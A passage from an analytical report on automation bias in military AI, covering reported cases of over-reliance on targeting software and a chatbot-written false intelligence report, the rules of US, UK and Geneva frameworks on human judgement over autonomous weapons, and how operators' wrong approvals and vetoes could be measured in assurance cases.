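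The Pentagon opened its inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress called for the results on 13 July. The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek. Until it does, "too much reliance on AI" remains a description from anonymous officials, and it could mean that an operator ignored contrary evidence, that a headquarters replaced analysts with software, or both.

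#### The report on a Chinese ship

In the same war, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report. CNN revealed the episode on 18 September. The main facts rest on its four anonymous sources, several of whom described the same operation. US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

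*How An AI Chatbot Seemingly 'Almost Started A War'* (Greenbaum, 2026) recounts that an analyst in the special operations forces used a chatbot that spring to combine public information and secret intercepted signals into an intelligence report. According to the report, the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, but the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. CNN did not specify what the ship was really carrying.

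The error nearly led to an armed boarding, according to a CNN account quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Two sources told CNN that armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of them and a third source said that military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped to produce it and found the mistake about the cargo. One source said that the report "almost started a war". A boarding might have led to fighting, but the source's claim was one person's judgement of what China would have done.

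Nobody has explained publicly what prompted the officials to look again, or how they established that the cargo was harmless. If someone traces such reports to their original evidence before every boarding, a safeguard worked, although very late. But the next false report might not be caught if this one was found only because an officer happened to doubt it. Greenbaum writes that the American government has no common standard for verifying AI-generated information, so it is hard to dismiss the possibility that the discovery was luck.

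Keating considers the episode a textbook case of automation bias. This may be true of the analyst, but Keating also acknowledges that no outsider knows exactly how the analyst used the chatbot. Misunderstanding the cargo records would be a different error from never opening them.

It fits the officers who planned the boarding less well. They seem to have learned only at the last moment that AI had helped to write the report, so they could not have adjusted their reliance on it before then. Until that point they were trusting a colleague, much as the captain of the *Vincennes* trusted the men who told him that the aircraft was descending.

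Schneider, who had earlier surveyed ground controllers about drones, told Keating that even before AI, intelligence officers failed to question their sources. With AI, she said, "it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment". Her explanation is plausible, because a chatbot can turn weak evidence into a well-written report in seconds, while an analyst working without one would have had to go through the evidence and might have noticed how weak it was. One incident cannot show whether false reports have become more common. But Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, rightly points out that the chatbot was under direct human supervision throughout. Several people could have stopped the report before aircraft took off, and apparently none did.

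### Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine both use drones that can follow a target on their own in the last part of an attack, after an operator has chosen it. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, describes this as the only large-scale use of machine vision in attacks so far. A drone that only follows a target its pilot has chosen is not an autonomous weapon, so most attacks with AI-equipped drones in the Ukraine war are poor evidence about autonomous weapons.

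#### A test near Bakhmut

*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an earlier test of drones that do count as autonomous weapons. About two years ago, ten drones attacked a field near the eastern city of Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers. Software identified the targets, and no person approved them. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that in the area selected for such an attack, "we know everything will be dead."

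The account warrants some caution because Kokhanovskyy makes drones and benefits if buyers think they are deadly, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz was arguing for a new treaty shortly before the talks in Geneva. Neither interest makes the account false. The deaths of two soldiers do not show that anybody relied on the drones too much, since the operators presumably wanted to hit enemy soldiers.

The risk in such an attack depends on who else could be in the area. Suppose ten people are there, and each has a 95% chance of being an enemy soldier, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them is someone else, such as a farmer or a friendly scout, is about 40%. If the drones attack everyone they find, the operators have to determine who is in the area before launch. They could reduce the risk by watching the area for longer or choosing a smaller one, but nobody would check each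 person after launch.

#### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Ukraine considers these the first civilian deaths from a Russian drone with experimental autonomous targeting.

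The deaths are not in doubt, but the evidence that the drone was autonomous comes from Ukrainian officials and experts who examined wreckage. According to Meduza, they found that the drones had no means of communicating with an operator, and that none of the roughly six in the group sent any radio signal. This is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone at the end, but by itself it does not prove that software chose a target, because a drone without a radio link could fly to a fixed point. To conclude that software chose the target, the investigators relied on the software they recovered, which they said had been trained to recognise particular kinds of targets. Officials showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, but the New York Times article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians.

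According to investigators, an operator sent the drone to the petrol station, where it was supposed to pick out a target such as a propane tank. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that the drone hit a wall and exploded before reaching its target, scattering shrapnel. The three people seem to have died because the drone failed to clear the wall, and there is no sign that the software mistook any of them for a target.

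A pilot with a working radio link might have avoided the wall, but might then have hit a propane tank and killed more people. A pilot who saw people sheltering nearby and cared about them could also have turned away. The crash alone therefore does not show that human control would have saved lives.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". They also selected a petrol station in a city, where anyone would expect to find people. It is not publicly known whether they believed the drone would hit only an isolated tank or accepted that civilians might die. If they believed it would hit only an isolated tank, they trusted it too much. If they accepted the risk to civilians, they did not trust it too much, because they were not relying on it to avoid them.

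Ukrainian officials say Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov says Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza noted in August that no deaths had been reported from those attacks. The systems may have avoided killing people, but they may also have attacked equipment, missed, or killed people whom nobody had yet counted.

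#### The danger to drone crews

Drone crews near the front are targets, and autonomy could change how much danger they face. The reports on Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia cover the people the drones attacked. They do not give the number of crews that either side hunts or kills, or compare losses among crews with and without autonomous drones. Claims that autonomy protects operators therefore still rest mainly on reasoning about what crews have to do.

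A crew that steers a drone by radio has to keep working until the attack ends, and its transmissions may help the enemy find it. A crew whose drone needs no radio link can leave after launch. Suppose a crew spends 60 minutes travelling to and from its launch site, 2 minutes launching a drone and 18 minutes flying it. Autonomy would cut the time at the site from 20 minutes to 2, but the whole mission only from 80 minutes to 62. This could save many lives if the enemy finds most crews by their radio signals, but would make the crew only a little safer if it finds them mainly on the roads.

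Commanders might also use the time saved to order more missions. Three missions with the autonomous drone would expose the crew for 186 minutes, more than twice as long as one mission with the radio-controlled drone. The extra missions might destroy weapons that would have killed other soldiers, so the risk to the army as a whole could fall even if the risk to the crew rose, which a count of crew deaths alone would not show.

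The crew's safety can also conflict with that of civilians. Once a crew has launched a drone without a radio link and driven away, nobody can call off the attack if a bus stops beside the target. A frightened crew has a strong reason to launch quickly and leave, even when a few more minutes of watching would have revealed the bus. Such a crew might rely on the drone despite knowing its weaknesses well, so a safer place to watch from would help more than further training about the drone's reliability.

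### Why the reports give no rate of misuse or disuse

Error rates calculated from these cases would not measure how often operators relied on software when they should not have. The rate would be 0.1% for one school among 1,000 targets, and 10% for 3,700 wrongly marked people among 37,000.

The figure for Iran has the same gaps as a count of accident inquiries. It includes only the one mistake that drew wide attention and omits every target that the software proposed and an operator rejected. If operators rejected 300 bad proposals before the first day's strikes and missed one, their checks worked far better than if they rejected none.

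The reported figures for Gaza describe the list produced by the Lavender software, but don't show what people would have done without it. The table compares Lavender's reported performance with that of three hypothetical groups of analysts working without the software.

| Who marks the targets | People marked | Wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender, as reported | 37,000 | 3,700 |
| Analysts who mark as many people and are wrong 15% of the time | 37,000 | 5,550 |
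| Analysts who mark as many people and are wrong 5% of the time | 37,000 | 1,850 |
| Analysts who mark a tenth as many people and are wrong 15% of the time | 3,700 | 555 |

If the army's analysts would have been wrong 15% of the time, relying on Lavender reduced mistaken identifications, and approving its list was not misuse by this measure. If they would have been wrong 5% of the time, the same approvals were misuse and put 1,850 additional people at risk. Nobody has published the analysts' error rate. It would have to come from analysts who worked on similar people with similar information, since a team that studies only senior commanders for months will make fewer mistakes.

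The last row probably has the most realistic numbers, because analysts working by hand could hardly have examined almost everyone in Gaza. In that row, the software has a lower error rate than the analysts but wrongly marks more than six times as many people, which is close to the concern about lost restraint. However, the analysts would leave about 30,000 militants unmarked, some of whom might go on to kill Israeli soldiers or civilians.

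Disuse is even harder to find in war reporting. Every failure of reliance that journalists have reported from Gaza and Iran involves too much trust in software. Over-reliance may be more common, but the reports could show the same pattern even if both errors were equally common. A bombed school leaves a ruin, victims and grieving families who can talk to reporters. If an officer instead distrusts a correct warning about a rocket launcher and leaves it alone, and the launcher kills six soldiers the next day, the army will record six deaths from enemy fire. Nobody will connect those deaths with the officer's distrust unless someone compares the launcher's position with the warnings the officer rejected.

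## What law, military policy and testing rules require to be shown

None of the main laws and policies on autonomous weapons requires an army to keep the warnings its officers receive and compare them with later losses. An army would have to do this to know how often its officers reject correct warnings. The laws and policies do call on armed forces to test weapons, train operators or check that attacks are lawful, and several call for human judgement or control. The table shows who judges compliance with each one and whether the evidence must cover how operators perform.

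| Document | Force | Who judges compliance | What they look for | Evidence of operators' performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (United States, revised 2023) | Binds the Pentagon | Senior defence officials | Realistic tests, an understandable interface, adequate training | Implied but not specified |
| Additional Protocol I, Article 36 (1977) | Binds states that have joined the treaty | The state that wants the weapon | Whether the law would prohibit its use | Not expressly required |
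| Additional Protocol I, Article 57 (1977) | Binds states that have joined the treaty | Commanders, and sometimes a court afterwards | Feasible checks and precautions in each attack | Only for the attack in question |
| JSP 936 (United Kingdom, 2024) | Binds the Ministry of Defence | Senior officers in the ministry | Assessed risks, testing throughout a system's life | Implied but not specified |
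| Political Declaration (2023) | Not binding | Each state for itself | Training that helps users limit automation bias | Not required |
| Geneva draft (December 2025) | Not binding | Each state for itself | Realistic simulations, training, measures against automation bias | Not expressly required |

### The American directive

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. In June 2026 the White House ordered another revision. The 2023 version requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of those weapons. The US government explained in 2018 that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and functions of the same weapon. The directive therefore does not require a human in the loop. A commander can exercise the required judgment by deciding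 when, where and why to launch a weapon that then finds its own targets. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a study for the US Army War College, counts nearly two dozen uses of "appropriate" in the short directive and complains that commanders cannot tell from it what they have to do.

Before formal development of most autonomous weapons begins, two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the project. A similar group must approve the weapon again before it is fielded. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles are exempt from the review but not from testing. The safety of these exempt weapons can depend on a supervisor noticing a mistake within seconds. The Patriot air defence system was doing much the same job when it shot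 down friendly aircraft in 2003.

Testers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or obtain further instructions. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, testers must evaluate it again. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, and the services must periodically review operator training.

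An armed force could do all this and still know little about what its operators contribute. Suppose a supervised air-defence weapon labels 1,000 objects as missiles, of which 980 are missiles and 20 are friendly aircraft. If the operators veto 18 of the 20 mistaken attacks, the weapon fires at two friendly aircraft. If tired operators in a real battle veto only six, it fires at 14. If they also veto 5% of the attacks on real missiles, 49 missiles get through. A tester could truthfully report that the weapon's labels were 98% accurate and that its operators understood the display, without measuring how often the operators vetoed either kind of attack.

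The directive allows a demanding official to insist that "realistic" tests include ordinary crews working under pressure, with some wrong labels that they do not expect. But it does not specify how to measure operators' reliance on the system or what level they must reach. Requiring an understandable interface is much weaker, because operators can still miss the information it displays. On the *Vincennes*, for example, the air-warfare adviser did not look at the readout in front of him that showed the airliner's altitude.

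The directive also requires safeguards against unintended engagements, which it defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The definition includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage. It clearly covers a weapon that strays from its area and hits a bus. It is less clear whether it covers an attack that an operator approves after software labels the bus a missile launcher, because the operator did intend to hit that vehicle. The safeguards therefore address some of the harm from misuse. They do not address harm from disuse, such as when an operator vetoes a sound interception and the incoming missile kills people on the base, because the veto does not cause an engagement.

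### Which weapons the rules cover

The Pentagon's classification of a weapon determines whether it needs senior review. A weapon that attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets chosen by an operator counts as semi-autonomous and generally doesn't need this review. A swarm of drones sent against one tank formation would be semi-autonomous, but if it then searches for individual tanks, it may be operating in a way that no senior official approved.

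In July 2026, while the Pentagon was under orders to revise the directive, Just Security argued that the directive's definitions needed an update rather than an overhaul. That October, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, Horowitz and Kahn proposed instead that lawmakers ask how autonomous a weapon is rather than whether it is autonomous.

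A scale of autonomy would help in judging operators if each level corresponded to a different task. An armed force might then have to provide one kind of evidence for people who approve each target and another for people who can only interrupt an attack. The present categories leave a large gap because the directive does not apply to software that is not part of a weapon system. A decision aid can therefore contribute to a thousand strikes in a day without being covered, even though its users' mistakes are just as deadly.

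### Judgement before launch

Deveraux thinks the debate focuses too much on what an operator can do once a weapon is active. He quotes Joseph Chapa, a former chief AI ethics officer for the Department of the Air Force, who said that whether there is a human in the loop "depends upon where we draw the loop". Deveraux argues that people are always in control of a weapon because they design it, give it a mission, and decide when and where to use it. He also argues that the Pentagon should spell out what they must do before launch.

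He would have the Pentagon certify the people who plan attacks with autonomous weapons and specify which commanders may authorise a launch. Staffs would use a checklist covering flight paths, the area of attack, permitted targets, and how long the weapon may operate without human contact. A certified staff that planned a lawful attack this way would have exercised the judgement that the directive requires.

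This approach suits a weapon like the Harpy, because nobody approves its targets one at a time. It would also give inspectors something more definite to check than the word "appropriate". But Deveraux wants to define the loop so broadly that no weapon could be outside human control, and a standard that every weapon meets offers no reassurance. If a staff completed the checklist but overestimated the weapon's ability to tell soldiers from farmers, and the weapon killed farmers, the staff would have met the standard despite misusing the weapon.

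Deveraux's proposal to certify operators could produce better evidence. The qualification would be modelled on the US Army's programme for joint fires observers, which combines academic work with evaluated, simulated missions. If the simulated weapon gave some wrong labels and some sound recommendations that looked doubtful, examiners could see whether future operators relied on it too much or too little. A course in which the simulated weapon always worked would repeat the mistake of the Patriot drills.

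Deveraux also recommends a formal database of mishaps, like the one the Pentagon keeps for aviation safety. Other units and the weapon's designers could then learn from a wrongful attack. But like accident inquiries, the database would miss the mistakes crews caught and the correct warnings they rejected, unless crews reported those too.

### Legal review and precautions in attack

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, contains two rules that bear on operators. One of these, Article 36, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state carries out its own reviews and does not have to publish them. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but it reviews new weapons as a matter of policy.

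According to the Red Cross's commentary on the Protocol, reviewers should consider how a state expects to use a weapon, but they need not foresee every possible misuse. That limit makes sense for deliberate abuse, because a soldier can aim almost any lawful weapon at a civilian. But people can rely too heavily on a weapon even when they use it exactly as their army intended. If trials show that most crews approve the software's labels within two seconds, then that is the expected use, and reviewers should judge the weapon on that basis. Article 36 can be read this way, especially since it covers methods of warfare as well as weapons, but it does not expressly require anyone to run such trials.

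Reviewers also need to know what the operator will rely on. EJIL: Talk! points out that the description of autonomous weapons adopted in Geneva in September 2026 might bring sensors and analytical software under Article 36, and that the combination of components may change with the circumstances. If a different radar finds the target from one day to the next, a crew that has learned when to distrust the first may know nothing about the second. Reviewers cannot test every combination in advance.

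Updates cause a similar problem. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) treats it as a familiar point that battlefield technology changes faster than armed forces do. Even an update that makes a weapon more accurate can leave its operators misjudging when to trust it. If they learned to reject a certain kind of label because it was usually wrong, they may keep rejecting it after engineers have fixed the fault.

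Article 57 requires people who plan or decide on attacks to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

These duties can apply to several people in the same attack. An officer who approves a name after 20 seconds, when ten minutes were available, may have failed to verify it. A commander who knows that operators seldom catch a system's mistakes, and still uses it in a crowded town, may have chosen the wrong method. The duty to cancel is harder to apply to an operator who never opens the video feed and so never sees a man unloading groceries with his children, because nothing has become apparent to that operator. Failing to look may still breach the duty to verify.

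Article 57 therefore governs how operators behave in each attack, but it does not require an army to show in advance that its operators usually check. It also does not cover disuse that endangers only the operator's own side, so soldiers who ignore a correct warning and die as a result have broken no rule about precautions for civilians.

### Training as a substitute for results

JSP 936, which the British Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, governs the ministry's use of AI, including in weapons. It gives senior officers responsibility for AI in their parts of the ministry, and it requires project teams to assess ethical risks and to test systems throughout their lives. British defence safety standards separately call for a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. If a weapon depends on an operator to stop wrongful attacks, a safety case without evidence about operators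 would be incomplete. But JSP 936 does not specify how often operators may accept wrong labels or reject right ones, so a project team could try to use training certificates as that evidence.

Dozens of states have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. They agree that people who use military AI, or approve its use, should have enough training to understand its capabilities and limits, make judgements that fit the context, and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding, and it does not require states to check whether the training works.

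That omission matters because there is little evidence that training reduces automation bias. In the comparison of West Point cadets with the public, participants' background in AI had almost no relation to whether they followed wrong advice. An armed force could record that every operator had completed a course on automation bias, yet its operators could accept as many wrong labels as before. They could also start rejecting more correct labels as well as wrong ones, so that fewer civilians might die but more missiles would get through.

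### The Geneva negotiations

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to work on draft rules. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), included a clause under which states should "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias".

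The clause identifies the problem but gives no way to tell whether a state has dealt with it. A state that gave its operators a lecture and a state that redesigned its displays and tested them with real crews could both say they had taken measures. There is no matching clause on disuse. A state could comply by making operators so wary that they hesitate to use a reliable weapon against a missile.

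Other provisions of the draft come closer to requiring evidence. Under these provisions, states should test weapons, including through realistic simulations of their use in operational environments, and provide understandable interfaces and training. They should also limit the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. Such simulations would normally involve operators, but the tests' stated purpose is to understand the weapon's capabilities, limitations and effects. During the negotiations, one delegation said that tests should reflect the unpredictability of real combat, according to a United Nations transcript.

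All these provisions use the word "should", and the draft describes the measures on testing and automation bias as additional to states' legal obligations. In *Box IV* (March 2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots objected to this and asked delegates to delete the phrase describing these measures as additional and to negotiate the text into a binding treaty.

#### What changed in September

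The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. But Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes, and delegates removed references to the design and development of weapons, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The group's chair later told delegates that the report contained a broad range of measures to reduce risk, but he did not mention automation bias. His remarks appear in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting at which Austria also complained that important paragraphs were missing.

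The loss of "reliability" and "traceability" weakens the case for collecting evidence about operators. To judge whether an operator trusts a weapon too much, evaluators need to know how reliable it is in the conditions of use. Without a record of what appeared on the operator's screen, investigators may be unable to tell whether the operator ignored a warning or never received it.

Delegates also replaced "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had recommended putting "human" before both "control" and "judgment", presumably because the new order could allow software to exercise the control. Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the change because, it said in a United Nations transcript, the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Turkey interpreted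 the phrase more narrowly, saying that it created no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use, according to another United Nations transcript.

#### The decision of 21 November

JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that states at the convention's review conference in November gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, but did not decide whether it would be binding. After drafting it, the experts will recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but the consensus rule allowed the United States, Russia and other opponents to block an immediate mandate for a treaty. The Swiss president of the conference called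 the compromise a "significant step forward".

A binding treaty would not necessarily produce better evidence about operators. If states made the clause on automation bias legally binding without changing its wording, each could still decide for itself what "as much as possible" meant. States could learn more by following a voluntary framework for measuring operators' wrong approvals and wrong vetoes in realistic exercises.

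### Meaningful human control

Many supporters of a treaty want it to guarantee "meaningful human control", but states have never agreed on what that means. Deveraux says it refers to human involvement throughout the process of finding and attacking a target, whereas the American phrase, "appropriate human judgment", is more permissive and concerns the critical parts of that process.

Human Rights Watch wants a treaty with rules on human control, and urged delegates to keep the provisions on predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also wants binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. A working paper presented by the ICRC (2026) recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting the targets of other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature.

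The United States prefers voluntary norms. Russia says existing law is enough. In September, its delegate agreed that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but said states should choose the forms and methods of control themselves. In a 2024 statement quoted by Deveraux, Russia rejected "meaningful human control", saying the concept had no general relation to law and politicised the discussions.

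The ICRC's restrictions would make the operator's task easier, because someone supervising a weapon that may attack only radars and tanks does not have to decide whether a man on a roof is a fighter. But the restrictions would do little to prevent friendly fire, since friendly tanks and fighter jets are also military by nature. The operator would also still have to notice when the weapon had mistaken a civilian lorry for a launcher.

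Both phrases are too vague to test. To make either testable, states would have to specify what an operator must be able to do, for example recognise a certain share of wrong labels in time to stop the attack, while allowing attacks to proceed on a certain share of correct ones. States can more easily agree on "control" or "judgment" when neither word commits them to a standard that their own crews might fail to meet.

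### When the human is a formality

A rule can require a person's involvement without giving them anything useful to do. In a September 2026 discussion of automated decisions about civilians, the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". It said that a reviewer must be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, adds that reviewers need real permission and practical power to act on their judgement in the time available, and argues that claims of meaningful oversight need evidence.

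Crick's conditions also apply to weapons. An officer with 20 seconds per name lacks time. A junior operator whose commander reprimands anyone who slows down the strikes lacks permission, even if the written rules grant it. An interface test would not reveal either problem, and more training would not solve them. An inspector would have to look at how long operators spend on each target, how often they refuse one, and what happens to them when they do. A low refusal rate would not prove that approval was a formality, because good software gives operators few reasons to refuse. Inspectors would also need to know how many approved targets were wrong.

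Supporters of requiring a human operator respond that somebody must answer for an unlawful attack. The December 2025 draft says that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, and it calls for internal investigations of possible violations. An operator who does not improve accuracy might therefore still be useful, because victims and courts would have a person to question.

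This reply is right that accountability needs a person, but it does not show that the person should be the operator. If an army allows 20 seconds for a check that takes ten minutes, the officer who set that limit is more responsible for the resulting mistakes than the operator who pressed the button. Blaming the operator could protect the people who designed the arrangement. Stop Killer Robots (2026) told delegates that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. That claim is too strong if it refers only to the operator's control, because a court can hold a commander responsible for launching a weapon that nobody could stop afterwards. But it is a fair objection to punishing an operator who had no chance to prevent the attack.

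To assign blame fairly, investigators need to know what the operator saw, how long the operator had to decide, and who determined both. The American directive requires that the relevant personnel be able to audit and explain autonomous weapons, which could help if the audit covers the operator's screen as well as the software. If the system records only who approved the attack, investigators cannot tell whether that person could realistically have refused.

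## How operators' decisions in combat could be studied to give assurance

A full record of an operator's screen can help investigators explain one attack, but it does not show how often other operators would make the same mistake. An army needs to know that before it relies on people to supervise a weapon. Hardly anyone has studied this. Shekh, Wiggins and Morrison (2025), in *Operator decision-making in the deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, screened 642 publications for research on what affects an operator's decision to deploy an autonomous weapon. None directly examined how operators in the field decide. Most were about governing, designing or developing the weapons.

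### Who needs assurance, and of what

Some engineers, including Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, use "assurance" for anything about a machine that raises or lowers its user's trust in it. By that definition, a display that reads "97% confident" gives the operator an assurance even if the figure is wrong. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) is stricter and requires that people with a stake in a system have sufficient grounds for confidence in a specific claim about it.

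The assurance each person needs depends on the decision they face. Operators of the interceptor battery at the airbase need to know which labels to doubt, how long they have, and whether a veto will stop the missile. Their commander has to decide whether to switch the battery to automatic fire tonight. In *It Takes a Village*, Jayanti and Avin (2024) interviewed 18 experts for a mock parliamentary inquiry into a fictional British autonomous weapon that had killed a civilian in Egypt. They concluded that commanders should know the weapon's track record in similar situations and what is new about the present one.

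A legal adviser has to judge whether a crew can verify a target in the time the weapon allows. Just Security argues that advisers must be involved from the beginning, because otherwise technical design choices settle questions of law. Legislators need to know how many crews failed the tests and whether anyone outside the programme checked the results, but they can do without the radar's technical details. Allies whose jets use the base need the error rate for their own aircraft. If their transponders are incompatible with the battery, most of its mistakes could involve their jets even if its average accuracy looked good.

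Civilians on a passing airliner or living beside the base can seldom see the evidence and have little reason to trust the army's account of it. An inspector who has a security clearance and does not answer to the army could examine it for them. Residents can also tell the testers where they would run when the sirens sound, which the testers need to know. Jayanti and Avin include the expected response of non-combatants among the things to consider before deployment.

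### An assurance case for one battery

Suppose the army wants to claim that trained crews supervising the battery on the loop stop wrongful attacks without leaving the base exposed. Under the British military guidance in ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a safety case covers "a given application in a given environment", so the army has to specify the software version, air traffic, expected threats and shift length.

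It also has to state the claim in numbers. Here, crews must veto at least 95% of attacks on friendly or civilian aircraft, and no more than 1% of attacks on real missiles and drones. If the battery labels 1,000 objects hostile and 20 of them are friendly or civilian aircraft, these limits allow it to fire at one of those aircraft and allow crews to wrongly spare about ten of the 980 real threats. The limits divide the risk between aircrew, passengers and people on the base, so commanders and legislators should set them before testing begins.

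The claim holds only if each of the following is true.

| Sub-claim | Evidence for it | How it could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 2% of the objects labelled hostile are friendly or civilian | Tests with objects of known identity, in a realistic mix | Real attacks are rarer than in the tests |
| Signs of a mistake appear in time | Replays that record when contrary evidence reaches the display | The evidence is on a page nobody has open |
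| Crews veto at least 95% of wrongful attacks | Exercises with planted wrong labels | Planted errors are easier to spot than real ones |
| Crews veto no more than 1% of sound attacks | The same exercises, with target drones as attackers | Crews behave differently when the drones are armed |
| A veto stops the weapon | Repeated tests of the controls and the missile | Damage or jamming cuts the link |
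| Conditions in service match those of the tests | Continuous logs of software, traffic, threats and shifts | The enemy changes its tactics |

Testers can press a veto button thousands of times, so the claim that the controls work is among the easiest to support. The weakest claim is that the tests match service conditions, because those conditions will depend partly on the enemy. No test can establish this in advance, so the army has to keep checking it for as long as the weapon is in use. If conditions no longer match the tests, the army has to stop relying on the rest of the assurance case.

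An assurance case can also fail because two organisations each assume that the other has done the difficult part. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) distinguishes a manufacturer's claim about a product's intended use from the operating organisation's claim about its actual use. The manufacturer might assume that crews will catch the battery's rare mistakes, while the army's instructors assume that mistakes are too rare to need much practice. Both could sincerely believe this without anyone having tested a crew with a faulty label.

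British practice makes this gap easy to overlook. In *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, Spayne, Lacey and colleagues (2024) explain that one set of authorities certifies that the Royal Navy's equipment is safe to operate, while another trains people to operate it safely. They compare this to a car's roadworthiness certificate and its driver's licence. They argue that the arrangement struggles when the equipment makes its own decisions, because the training authorities cannot assess a model's training data and the equipment authorities cannot certify its judgement in the usual way. They propose a further category of assurance, "safe to operate itself safely".

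That proposal came from a doctoral project that ran from June 2022 to June 2026, with tuition funded by the Royal Navy, according to Cranfield University's *Safe to operate itself safely*. The project's early results are more about institutions than operators. In 20 interviews with defence and industry staff, most participants confused automated systems with autonomous ones. Spayne and colleagues were checking their model through further interviews, which can show whether officials find it workable but not whether a crew vetoes the right attacks.

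American programmes can also proceed without this evidence. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) follows a hypothetical targeting aid through the Pentagon's procedure for acquiring software. It finds that the procedure includes no dedicated document on human oversight and no fixed check that such oversight is technically possible before development starts in earnest. Managers could add both, but they could also skip them if pressed for time.

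### What to measure

Four measures would cover most of the battery's assurance case: how often crews follow wrong advice, how often they reject right advice, how long each decision takes, and who gets hurt. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, give simple formulas for the errors of reliance:

Misuse = wrong cues accepted / wrong cues seen

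Disuse = right cues rejected / right cues seen

These formulas suit a decision aid that waits for an answer. For a weapon that fires unless someone stops it, they omit the worst failures because they count only the wrong labels the operator has seen. If a battery wrongly labels 20 aircraft, and the operator notices ten of the labels and vetoes nine, misuse is 10% by the formula, but the battery attacks 11 of the 20 aircraft, or 55%. The count for a supervised weapon has to include every wrong label, whether or not the operator noticed it.

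As in the laboratory experiments, testers need to know how the same crews perform without the labels before they can interpret either rate. Time per decision can also be ambiguous, because a crew that vetoes an attack in four seconds may have recognised an airliner or panicked. A log of when the operator opened each piece of evidence would help distinguish the two.

Testers should count harm separately for the operators, nearby troops, allied aircrew and civilians. Nobody is killed in an exercise, so testers have to estimate the harm each missed drone or mistaken launch would have caused. They should publish the raw errors beside those estimates, because the estimates depend on assumptions. If testers assume that every missed drone would have hit an empty runway, for example, a crew that missed many drones will appear to have done no harm.

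#### Results from a naval trial

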